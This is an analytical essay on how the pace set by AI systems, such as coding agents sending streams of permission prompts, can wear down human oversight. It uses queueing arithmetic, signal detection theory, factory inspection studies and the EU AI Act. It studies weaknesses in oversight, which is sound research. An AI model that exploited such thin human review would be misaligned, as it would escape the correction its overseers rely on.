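# How satisfaction in keeping pace can erode human oversight of AI-paced work

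## What overseeing AI-paced work requires

Human oversight of AI means noticing when an AI system is wrong, questioning it, and correcting or stopping it. Regulators and companies rely on this oversight as a safeguard in fields such as hiring, medicine and software development. Much of it is now AI-paced, meaning that an AI system determines when the next item arrives or how soon a person must respond. A fast pace can leave people without time to question the system. It may also make keeping up so satisfying that they no longer want to question it. This second effect is less familiar and harder to test.

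Suppose a software developer supervises a coding agent, a program that plans a task, edits files and runs commands by itself. Before certain actions, the agent stops and shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve that action. The prompts come about once a minute for four hours, and she reads and approves each one. By noon the feature works, the agent has rarely had to wait, and she is pleased with her morning. She has approved 240 actions and questioned none. Her approval rate is close to the average, since users approve 97% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

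Her record doesn't prove that she oversaw the agent badly, since all 240 actions may have been harmless and she may have done her real checking earlier. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that the developers did part of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and drafting a plan with it. They rarely watched it act. One had stopped critiquing every step because it was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews are better evidence of how experienced users oversee agents than of how well their methods work.

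### Four steps, and what each one needs

Suppose one of the 240 commands would have deleted a folder that the developer still needed. To stop it, she would have had to take four steps, each with different requirements: notice something odd about the command, doubt that the agent had a good reason for it, investigate by opening the folder, and intervene by refusing the command.

| Step | Time | Skill | Authority | Motive |
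|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A few seconds of real attention per item | Knowing what normal output looks like | Access to the files and logs behind the item | Caring to look at items that are nearly always fine |
| Doubt | A pause before the response is due | Knowing how this system tends to fail | Standing to question it without proof | Willingness to disturb work that is going well |
| Investigate | Minutes or hours, hard to predict | Enough domain knowledge to test the output | Permission to let the queue wait | Persistence when the likely finding is "nothing wrong" |
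| Intervene | Enough left before the action takes effect | Knowing which correction will work | Power to refuse, reverse or stop | Readiness to answer for the delay |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work a little differently, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to act. Doubt deserves its own step because people can notice a cue and still explain it away. How they interpret it depends partly on how bad they expect an error or an interruption to be.

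Time matters most for investigation. An overseer can notice possible problems while keeping up with the queue, but looking closer requires slack, which is time not already taken up by the flow of work. Without slack, an overseer will miss silent defects, errors that pass the visible checks and show up only under closer examination. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a habit that lets such errors through.

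Authority may affect more than the last step. In the drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether powerless overseers also look less carefully, though it would hardly be surprising if they did.

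*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes motive a necessary condition of effective oversight. It says a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over it, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions, which means that she actually wants to reduce the risk. Someone who won't make the effort fails even if she meets the other three conditions. The paper also charts which influences help or harm each condition, and it lists time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and causal power but not to intentions. The chart is conceptual and isn't presented as complete, but it reflects a natural assumption that a rushed overseer wants to check and can't.

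### From tempo to missed errors

The satisfaction hypothesis drops that assumption. It runs as a chain:

1. The AI system sets the tempo.
2. Slack shrinks as items arrive closer together.
3. Keeping up becomes rewarding, because an empty queue is a clear goal and the person can see herself reaching it.
4. She stops questioning the terms of the work, including how fast the items come and how much of a look each one gets.
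5. Errors pass.

The fourth link is known as consent in labour-process theory, a branch of sociology concerned with how employers turn hired time into effort. Consent here means that workers take an active part in work on terms they did not set and seldom contest while doing it.

This chain can weaken oversight by two routes. On the capacity route, the overseer misses errors because she has lost slack, regardless of how she feels. On the inclination route, she finds keeping pace rewarding and consents to it, so she no longer wants to look closely even when she could.

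Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a compact statement of the capacity route. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

The developer has 240 minutes for 240 prompts. If a proper review takes three minutes on average, with most prompts needing seconds and a few needing half an hour, she has 720 minutes of work and time for a third of it. Naito proposed the inequality with patent offices, courts and peer review in mind and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to any queue.

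It also shows where inclination can affect oversight, because L depends on the depth of review that somebody requires. An overseer who spends one minute per prompt has brought the load back within her capacity by lowering the standard, and the morning looks like a success to her. Her utilisation, the share of her working time that arriving work takes up, would be 100% whether or not she lowered the standard.

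Halving the number of prompts a worker has to review could help show why her checking is thin. If she lacked capacity, she should use the extra time to investigate, and catch more. If she lacked inclination, she might use it to run a second agent and check as little as before. Extra staff and slower queues address a lack of capacity, while a lack of inclination calls for a change in what feels like doing well. The two problems can also make each other worse, since a person who enjoys the speed may take on more work and use up the time she had for checking.

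The hypothesis has an obvious weakness in its last step, from accepting the pace of the work to accepting bad items. Many people do fast work without complaint and still reject what is wrong, so the hypothesis holds only if accepting the pace makes people more willing to accept bad items.

It also runs against a respectable view in work psychology. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, suggests that making oversight jobs motivating and satisfying could make people more likely to intend to do them properly. Sterz and colleagues also count a satisfying job as a help. Both views can hold if the effect depends on what the overseer finds satisfying. Enjoying an empty queue may discourage checking, even though enjoying catching mistakes encourages it. Pay and appraisal also matter because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, productivity targets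 can reward the rapid acceptance of AI output. An overseer trying to meet such a target might check little even without enjoying the work.

### Older and simpler explanations

Engineers knew long before coding agents that people supervise automation badly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who distrust human operators still leave them whatever the designers can't automate, and also ask them to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than they do. She noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient.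 Bainbridge's operators were mostly bored, though, while the developer with her 240 prompts is busy and cheerful, so the point about rate applies to her more easily than the point about vigilance.

Four explanations of weak review don't involve pleasure in speed, including automation bias and fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. It doesn't depend on pace, so it should appear even when people work at a speed they chose. Fatigue builds up over hours and lifts with rest. It could explain careless review late in the afternoon, but the hypothesis concerns people who are still rested and content in the middle of the morning.

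Habituation can be hard to tell apart from tiredness. People respond less to a stimulus as it repeats, so the two-hundredth identical prompt gets less attention than the first, whatever the reader's mood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve, but that could well be habituation. A rest break should cure tiredness, while rarer or more varied prompts should cure habituation.

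The most serious rival explanation is rational trust, which implies that nothing has gone wrong. If an agent errs once in a thousand actions and most errors are easy to undo, checking every action is a waste of time. Sterz and colleagues accept that people act rationally when they stop watching a reliable system, though they add that a long period without incident can make people careless. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to follow in full.

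If developers' trust in agents is rational, they should check more when the stakes or the chance of error are higher. The interviews contain evidence for and against this. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on throwaway demonstrations, which is sensible. But developers also tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least, where their own judgement was less reliable. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". If the satisfaction hypothesis is right, checking should depend more on the queue of waiting work than on the risk, so a dangerous command that arrives while a developer is working in a steady rhythm should get the same glance as a harmless one.

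These explanations can all apply to the same person at once, and researchers can't separate them using only a log of approvals. They would have to vary the pace of work while keeping the system's reliability, the session length and the number of repetitions fixed, and measure both enjoyment and missed errors.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to the task must be able to:

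- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt.

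The article covers skill and authority fairly well but contains nothing on workload, pace or time per decision. Naito reads it as assuming that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, which a fast queue puts in doubt. On motive, Sterz and colleagues found that the Act is concerned with actions and has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions. They also point to Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A court might read "support" to include enough time, but the word alone doesn't settle the question.

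As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May, which analysed the Omnibus while it was still a proposal. The developer's coding agent may never come under Article 14, since the Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for.

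### An analogy from factories and platforms

Studies of factory workers and of people who work through platforms such as delivery apps provide most of the evidence that keeping pace can be satisfying and that this satisfaction can keep people from contesting the terms of their work. Machine operators, for instance, made a game of "making out", their term for reaching the output that earned a piecework bonus. None of these workers had the job of deciding whether a machine's judgement was sound.

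That difference could make contentment with the pace more harmful in an overseer than in a machinist, or less. A machinist who never questions the rate can still turn out good parts, and an inspector may catch the bad ones. An overseer's job is to question, and often nobody checks after her, so the same contentment could do far more harm. But she also knows that her job is to find fault, which may protect her in a way that nothing protected the machinist. Only studies of reviewers can settle this, by testing whether people who enjoy a fast queue miss more than people who work through it just as fast without enjoying it.

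## How machines set the pace and use up slack

Machines set the pace of human work long before AI did. Oversight depends most on what that pace lets a worker delay, which speed alone doesn't determine. Two inspectors could each handle 60 items an hour, but one may be free to set an awkward item aside and question it, while the other has to let it continue down the line.

### Four kinds of pacing

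| Pacing | Example | What the worker can delay | What a three-minute question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid machine pacing | A conveyor carries boards past a grader | Nothing | A proper look at every board that passes meanwhile |
| Pacing with a buffer | Boards collect on a table between two machines | Any board, until the table is full | Space on the table, and then a stopped machine |
| Computer queue | Software shows a content moderator the next post as soon as she closes the last | The post on her screen | A longer queue and a slower time on her record |
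| Self-paced work under a quota | A claims assessor must finish 40 files by Friday | Any file, in any order, but not the total | Less time for the other files |

Most jobs mix these types. A moderator, for example, may have both a queue and a daily quota. But the differences still affect how well people can check the work. On a rigid line, a grader who stops to re-examine a doubtful board has to let the next few pass unchecked. A buffer lets her examine it and still see the others, which is why buffers are among the remedies for hasty review.

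A computer queue is like a buffer that never fills, since no post disappears while the moderator thinks. Nothing physically stops her from spending ten minutes on one post, but she is not otherwise free to do so. The software picks the next item and can time her on it, and her manager can see how many are waiting.

### Pace without a conveyor

By this scheme, the developer with her 240 permission prompts has an easy job, because her agent stops at each prompt and waits as long as she takes to answer. If agents make people hurry, the cause must be something other than a time limit on their answers.

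Part of the pressure comes from how quickly agents finish. The median work step in Claude Code takes about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic research. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Developers have too little time for other work during a 45-second step and too much time to just wait during a 45-minute run, so either way it makes sense to start a second agent, and then a third. Finished work then arrives while the developer is reading something else.

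One Anthropic employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which became the headline of an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). An engineer compared the agents to small children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) argues that the agents have a poor model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile. If every request looks urgent, a supervisor can't tell which ones can safely wait and will tend to answer them all quickly.

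Idle agents also look like waste. An idle factory machine is expensive because the owner has paid for it whether or not it runs. An agent waiting for an answer does almost no computing, so its idleness adds little expense, though it delays the project. Companies measure this idle time anyway. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, called human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Hochstein noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

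The 80% figure includes all human delay, so a minute spent thinking hard about an answer adds as much to it as a minute at lunch. It also doesn't show that employees have time to spare. If someone rotates among five agents, giving each a minute of attention, and each agent then works for a minute, every agent is idle for four minutes in five, or 80% of the time, even though the person is working constantly.

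A manager who watches this number will want faster answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how well people oversee agents' actions, alongside AI's share of research work and the allocation of computing power. A pause to investigate, which counts as a loss when speed is measured, might count as a success on a measure of oversight.

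### What Anthropic counted

News coverage of the workforce study highlighted a rise in what the study calls meta-work, from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) places the rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, a period of about six months. Meta-work includes planning and review for other agents and monitoring their work, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the study. "Managing agents" is therefore a loose description of the category, although most of the growth did come from that work, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

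The percentages also describe sessions, not working hours. An automatic classifier assigned them using one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a doubling, but one line is weak evidence of what somebody was doing, and outsiders can't check the classifier because Anthropic published no raw data. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that supervision has become hasty. Some of the new work is an attempt to supervise, such as building dashboards and arranging for agents to review one another.

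The study's figures on volume relate more directly to slack. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every human hour. On a broader count that included agents nobody was directing, agents had passed humans in March. According to Park, the researchers added up the hours of all the subagents in a session, left out waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. So the ratio depends heavily on how many agents run in parallel, and six hours of agent work doesn't necessarily contain six hours of material for a person to check.

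To estimate how long people would need to read everything, the researchers converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the weekly results per person:

- marketing and communications: 12 hours
- legal, policy and trust: 26 hours
- finance and accounting: 43 hours
- engineering and research: 424 hours

Reading all of the output would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 9% of it. This is the clearest evidence that agents can produce more than their supervisors can review, though it measures reading time rather than review time. As an estimate of review time, 424 hours is too high because nobody needs to read every line of an agent's working output, but it is too low for the parts that matter because checking a difficult piece of code takes much longer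 than reading it.

In the same study, engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and directory. This is reassuring, because one might expect more reversals if thin review were letting through a lot of bad code. But engineers reverse only the mistakes that somebody finds, so silent defects don't appear in this comparison until they cause trouble.

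### When output keeps growing

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. They present it as a risk to plan for and don't measure how often it happens.

Naito calculates that if the time needed for review grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity, the load will eventually exceed capacity. This happens however much spare capacity there was at the start, because compound growth overtakes linear growth. Slowing the growth in load helps far more than adding reviewers. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays saturation by only 2.6 years.

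Naito had in mind institutions that can't easily control what people send them. The Japan Patent Office, for instance, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But a company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them, so if they produce more than its staff can check, the company has allowed it. This may not feel like a choice to the Anthropic employee who described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

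Employees can also have other agents do some of the checking, as they do at Anthropic. Naito objects that somebody must then check those agents. That is a fair point about final responsibility, but even an imperfect filter would leave a person much less to read if it reliably picked out the riskiest tenth of the output.

### The price of a question

Even a reviewer who can keep up with her queue may take a long time to catch up after stopping to look into a question. Suppose each item takes her one minute and nine items arrive every ten minutes, so that her utilisation is 90%. If she stops for three minutes to investigate something, 2.7 items pile up. When she returns, she clears one item a minute, but new ones arrive at 0.9 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 0.1 a minute. She needs another 27 minutes to clear it, and is back on pace 30 minutes after she stopped.

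In general, let u be her utilisation and x the length of the pause in minutes. The pause creates a backlog of ux minutes of work. She reduces it by 1 − u minutes for every minute she spends on the queue, so catching up takes ux/(1 − u) minutes. Adding the pause itself gives

x + ux/(1 − u) = x/(1 − u).

| Utilisation | Time until she is back on pace after a 3-minute check | Such checks she can fit into four hours |
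|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 40 |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 98% | 150 minutes | 1 |

The busier a reviewer is, the longer she takes to catch up after pausing over a question, and at 100% of capacity she never does. Raising her workload from 90% to 98% looks like a small gain in efficiency, but it cuts her slack from 10% to 2%, so catching up takes five times as long.

The calculation assumes that items keep arriving at a steady average rate whatever she does, that nobody helps her, that she skips nothing and that she spends as long on each item as before. If items arrive at random, the formula can still give the average recovery time, but some recoveries will be much shorter and others much longer.

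In practice, the last assumption is probably the first to fail. The reviewer at 98% faces two and a half hours of catching up. If she cuts each look from 60 seconds to 50, she is back on pace after about 16 minutes, but she has made up for a careful look at one item by looking slightly less carefully at some 16 others. Whether she then misses more is a question for experiments on time pressure.

The formula can also make a pause seem more harmful than it is. At 98%, about 147 items arrive before she catches up, but they wait a minute and a half on average and never more than three minutes. In many settings, these delays would leave nobody worse off. She would be behind for 150 minutes, which is unpleasant if she or her manager is watching the queue but otherwise may not matter.

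Even less is lost by pausing when agents stop and wait. If a developer with one agent thinks for three minutes, she loses three minutes, because no further prompts arrive while the agent is stopped. With five agents, she loses at most 15 minutes of agent time. The structure of her work therefore leaves her fairly free to ask questions, and the pressure not to must come mainly from how many agents she runs and how she and her employer regard an idle one.

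### What machine pacing did to factory workers

The best-known field study of machine pacing and stress took place at a sawmill in northern Sweden, where researchers collected data in 1974. In *Studying stress in a sawmill*, Johansson recalls that Scandinavian unions were then attacking working conditions in mechanised industry, and that reform needed a better scientific basis. In *Social Psychological and Neuroendocrine Stress Reactions in Highly Mechanised Work*, Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) compared 14 workers whose jobs they considered high-risk with 10 others.

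The 14 workers cut, edged and graded wood at a pace the machines set. Student notes on GoConqr describe the other 10 as repair and maintenance workers, while Get Revising's *Johansson et al. (78)* calls them cleaners whose work was varied and self-paced. Both groups worked shifts for a piece rate that depended on group output. Four times a day, the researchers took urine samples to measure stress hormones, recorded body temperature and asked the workers to rate their mood and alertness. They did the same on a rest day for a baseline.

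In the first sample of the working day, the machine-paced group's adrenaline was already twice its baseline, and it kept rising until the end of the shift. The comparison group's adrenaline peaked in the morning at about one and a half times its baseline and then declined. The machine-paced workers also felt more rushed and irritated.

This study is unusually relevant because the graders had to judge each board before the next one came. But the sample was small, with only 24 workers. The machine-paced jobs were also more repetitive and carried more responsibility, so we can't tell how much of the stress came from the machine's pace. Steptoe and colleagues (1993) got closer to an answer by holding speed constant. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work from the International Labour Organization, reports their finding that an externally set pace raises blood pressure and heart rate more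 than a self-chosen pace at the same speed.

That result suggests that control matters as well as speed. Karasek's demand-control model, developed in the 1970s, holds that demanding work is most stressful when people have little say over how they do it. The ILO Encyclopaedia contrasts the model with earlier theories of stress, which concerned unavoidable physical threats. People design the demands of a modern workplace and can change them. On this view, an engineer who decides how many agents to run should be less stressed than a sawmill worker, even if both are busy all day.

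Adrenaline is an unreliable measure of suffering. Frankenhaeuser, who worked with Johansson, proposed that it rises when people are mentally aroused or doing something demanding, while the hormone cortisol rises when they are distressed. A person who loves a fast queue might therefore have as much adrenaline as one who hates it. The sawmill workers' reported irritation is better evidence that they disliked the pace.

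Salvendy (1976) studied industrial workers for a year and found that 45% preferred machine-paced work, 45% preferred to set their own pace and 10% liked neither, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011). *Work Pacing* also draws on a 1981 analysis of 85 studies, nearly half of them done in laboratories, to recommend that people do tasks with a high mental or perceptual load at their own pace. Checking an AI system's work is surely such a task, so a reviewer might prefer machine pacing even though setting her own pace would suit the work better.

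*Work Pacing* also names uncertainty as the largest contributor to stress and recommends feedback on performance as a remedy. A counter that shows how many items remain gives a reviewer that kind of feedback, and might make a fast pace more comfortable without slowing it.

### What people do with spare time

Research on idle time gives some reason to doubt that lowering utilisation would restore oversight. For *The Downside of Downtime*, Brodsky and Amabile (2018) surveyed American workers and found that involuntary idle time was common in every type of occupation. They estimated that employers paid about $100 billion a year in wages for it. In their experiments, people who expected to have nothing to do after a task worked more slowly. They slowed down most as the idle period approached, the reverse of the usual rush before a deadline. The effect was weaker when people expected to be able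 to amuse themselves afterwards, for example by browsing the internet.

A reviewer with a half-empty queue might behave in the same way and spread her usual quick look over more minutes. Her time per item would rise, which would look like more careful work even if she opened no extra files. The parallel isn't exact, because Brodsky and Amabile studied people who had nothing useful to do, whereas a reviewer can nearly always find something to check. But she has to want to check it, and extra time from her employer doesn't by itself give her a reason to.

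Spare time can also go to other work. The median employee at Anthropic spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and according to the workforce study, "a break from managing the agents typically looks like jumping into a meeting". Part of the increase is due to the company's growth, and some of those meetings may well improve decisions about what the agents should do, but they still take up time that somebody could have spent reading the output.

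## What time pressure does to checking

A reviewer who has fallen behind can catch up by looking at each item for 50 seconds instead of 60. How much accuracy she loses depends on the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of people to make more mistakes as they work faster. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies of inspection, which gave similar results whatever the product. It also offers a method for calculating the most economical speed, so it treats some missed faults as acceptable.

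The trade-off holds where the worker's own resources, such as attention, set the limit. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* points out that changes to the whole system can improve both speed and quality, as a better microscope might. If a reviewer's tools stay the same, though, less time should mean more mistakes. She can pass a bad item or stop a good one, and time pressure may affect these two mistakes differently.

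### Seeing less and objecting less

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell bad items from good ones and, separately, how readily they object. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that she objects whenever the evidence passes her threshold. Bad items give more evidence on average, but some good items look odd and some bad ones look fine.

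Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, written c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of bad items she catches and F the share of good items she wrongly stops. The usual formulas, set out for instance in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

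c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A reviewer with a positive c leans towards letting things pass. The technical term is "conservative", which is confusing here because a conservative reviewer lets more errors through.

Suppose she checks 200 AI-written replies to customers, of which 20 are bad. When she is careful, she catches 16 of the 20 (H = 0.80) and wrongly stops 18 of the 180 good ones (F = 0.10). Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her criterion is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Then the queue speeds up and she catches only 10. This could happen in two ways:

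| | Bad replies caught (of 20) | Good replies stopped (of 180) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 18 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Sees less | 10 | 18 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Objects less | 10 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.06 |

She may have become worse at telling bad replies from good ones. Or she may tell them apart as well as ever but now need more evidence before she stops one, in which case F has fallen to about 0.017.

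Her criterion, c, rises in both cases, even though the reviewer who sees less stops as many good replies as before. It rises for that reviewer because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, which moves as they come closer together. A higher c therefore doesn't prove reluctance unless d′ has held steady.

A manager who knows only that the reviewer caught half the bad replies can't tell which change has taken place. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, concludes that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Everyday records can even be misleading. When the reviewer was careful, 16 of her 34 objections were justified, or 47%. After she started objecting less, 10 of her 13 objections were justified, or 77%. A manager who tracks needless objections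 would think the reviewer had improved, even though the number of bad replies reaching customers had risen from four to ten.

A fast pace may weaken oversight through lost capacity or lost inclination, and either can lower a reviewer's sensitivity or raise her criterion. Matching lower sensitivity to lost capacity and a higher criterion to lost inclination is therefore only a reasonable first guess. A reviewer who has stopped caring may skim, which lowers her sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues list poor motivation, along with poor attention and training, among the things that can impair the detection of warning signs. A reviewer who cares a great deal may still raise her criterion because she is so busy that a single pause would put her behind for hours. So a higher criterion at unchanged sensitivity is good evidence that someone objects less readily, but it doesn't show whether she enjoys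 the pace, fears her manager or trusts the system.

### Inspectors at a machine's pace

Factory inspection provides the closest older evidence on these two kinds of mistake. Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, tested nine women who had inspected computer chips at IBM for at least six months. The women examined chips through a microscope, and 18% of the chips had visible defects. A dial beside them had one pointer that moved at the required speed and another that moved with each decision, so they could see when they were falling behind.

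Each inspector worked at her normal speed of a few seconds per chip, at twice that speed, and at three slower speeds. The values in the last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the group's error rates.

| Speed | Defective chips missed | Good chips rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 29.6% | 1.8% | 2.63 | 0.78 |
| Normal | 23.2% | 2.2% | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| Slower (average of three speeds) | 17.0% | 2.6% | 2.90 | 0.49 |

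The inspectors missed more as they sped up. They seem to have become both worse at telling bad chips from good ones and less willing to reject chips. The evidence that they became less willing is weak, because part of the rise in c follows from the fall in d′, as in the example of the customer replies, and the rest depends on differences in how often they rejected good chips, which were too small to be statistically significant. The inspectors more clearly leaned towards acceptance at every speed. Schoonard and colleagues inferred that they were mainly trying not to reject good chips, although their job was to find bad ones.

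The effect of speed also depended on the kind of defect, which the average doesn't show. At normal speed, the inspectors missed 6% of the chips with too little clearance at the edge, and doubling the speed made no real difference. The hardest faults to see were features that touched where they shouldn't or had become too narrow in one place. The inspectors missed 56% of these at normal speed and 86% at double speed. Silent defects in AI output are more like these faults than like a bad edge. So if the 50-second look makes the reviewer miss more errors, she will probably miss the subtle ones first, and a catch rate dominated by obvious errors might barely change.

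Extra time helped only up to a point. With one and a half times as long per chip, the inspectors missed 16.5% of the defective ones, and with three times as long they still missed 16.4%. They checked best at these slower speeds but found them tedious and boring. Schoonard and colleagues thought this might be because the inspectors had trained at a faster pace, but much less experienced people said similar things in another of the team's experiments.

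Fast workers aren't necessarily careless. In a separate test with slides of chips, Schoonard and colleagues could compare speed and accuracy for five inspectors, and the two most accurate were also the two fastest. To learn how speed affects checking, a company therefore has to change the speed at which the same people work, rather than compare its fast reviewers with its slow ones.

### Who controls the clock

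If machine pacing does harm only by cutting the time per item, reviewers who set their own pace should do no better than reviewers given the same time by a machine. In *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986), 12 psychology students looked for flaws in a cross made of letters. The six machine-paced students were right 85% of the time when they saw each display for half a second, and 90% when they saw it for a full second. The six who set their own pace took 1.1 seconds on average and were right 94% of the time. The gap between 90% and 94% was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six people in each group. These accuracy figures also combine missed flaws with false alarms, so we can't tell from them which kind of mistake the machine's pace produced.

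Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, used a stricter design. Some people could press a button to delay the next circuit diagram, while matched controls could not. Schlegel and Beneke summarise the result as favouring self-pacing, but Eskew and Riche's own summary is narrower and concerns the criterion, or how readily people objected. They had also measured whether people tended to think events depended on their own actions or on outside forces. Among people with the button, those who thought events depended on their own actions objected less readily than the others and raised fewer false alarms, but among people without it, they objected more readily and raised more. Control over the pace may therefore affect how willing people are to object, but not in the same direction for everyone.

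Faster work doesn't always produce more errors. *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* (1986) reports on 12 people who learned to sort a simulated product into four quality grades and then worked under six conditions that differed in speed and rigidity. They were equally accurate in all six. The only measure that changed was heart rate variability, which the researchers used as an index of mental effort. People may have stayed accurate under pressure by trying harder.

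*Speed, Accuracy and Power of Attention in Prolonged Work Tasks* supports the idea that effort matters as well as speed. People told to work faster did so and made more errors. Those told to be more accurate mainly paid more attention, and their errors didn't fall as much as expected. A reviewer can thus stay accurate at a faster pace for a while if she is willing to put in the effort, so her motive matters even when the problem looks like a simple lack of time.

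### AI advice against the clock

The IBM inspectors formed their own opinion of each chip, but a person overseeing AI usually sees the system's answer before forming her own, and may adopt it to save time. If time pressure increases automation bias in this way, people should accept more wrong advice when they are in a hurry.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate shown. In both rounds, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted automation bias whenever an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA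 test, and the expert then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. With so few cases, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of up to four percentage points in either direction. The experts also never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

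The errors may have become more severe. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance because there were too few cases for the data to reliably meet the assumptions of the standard tests. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI in general. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) further analysed the same 28 people, using a scale on which 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

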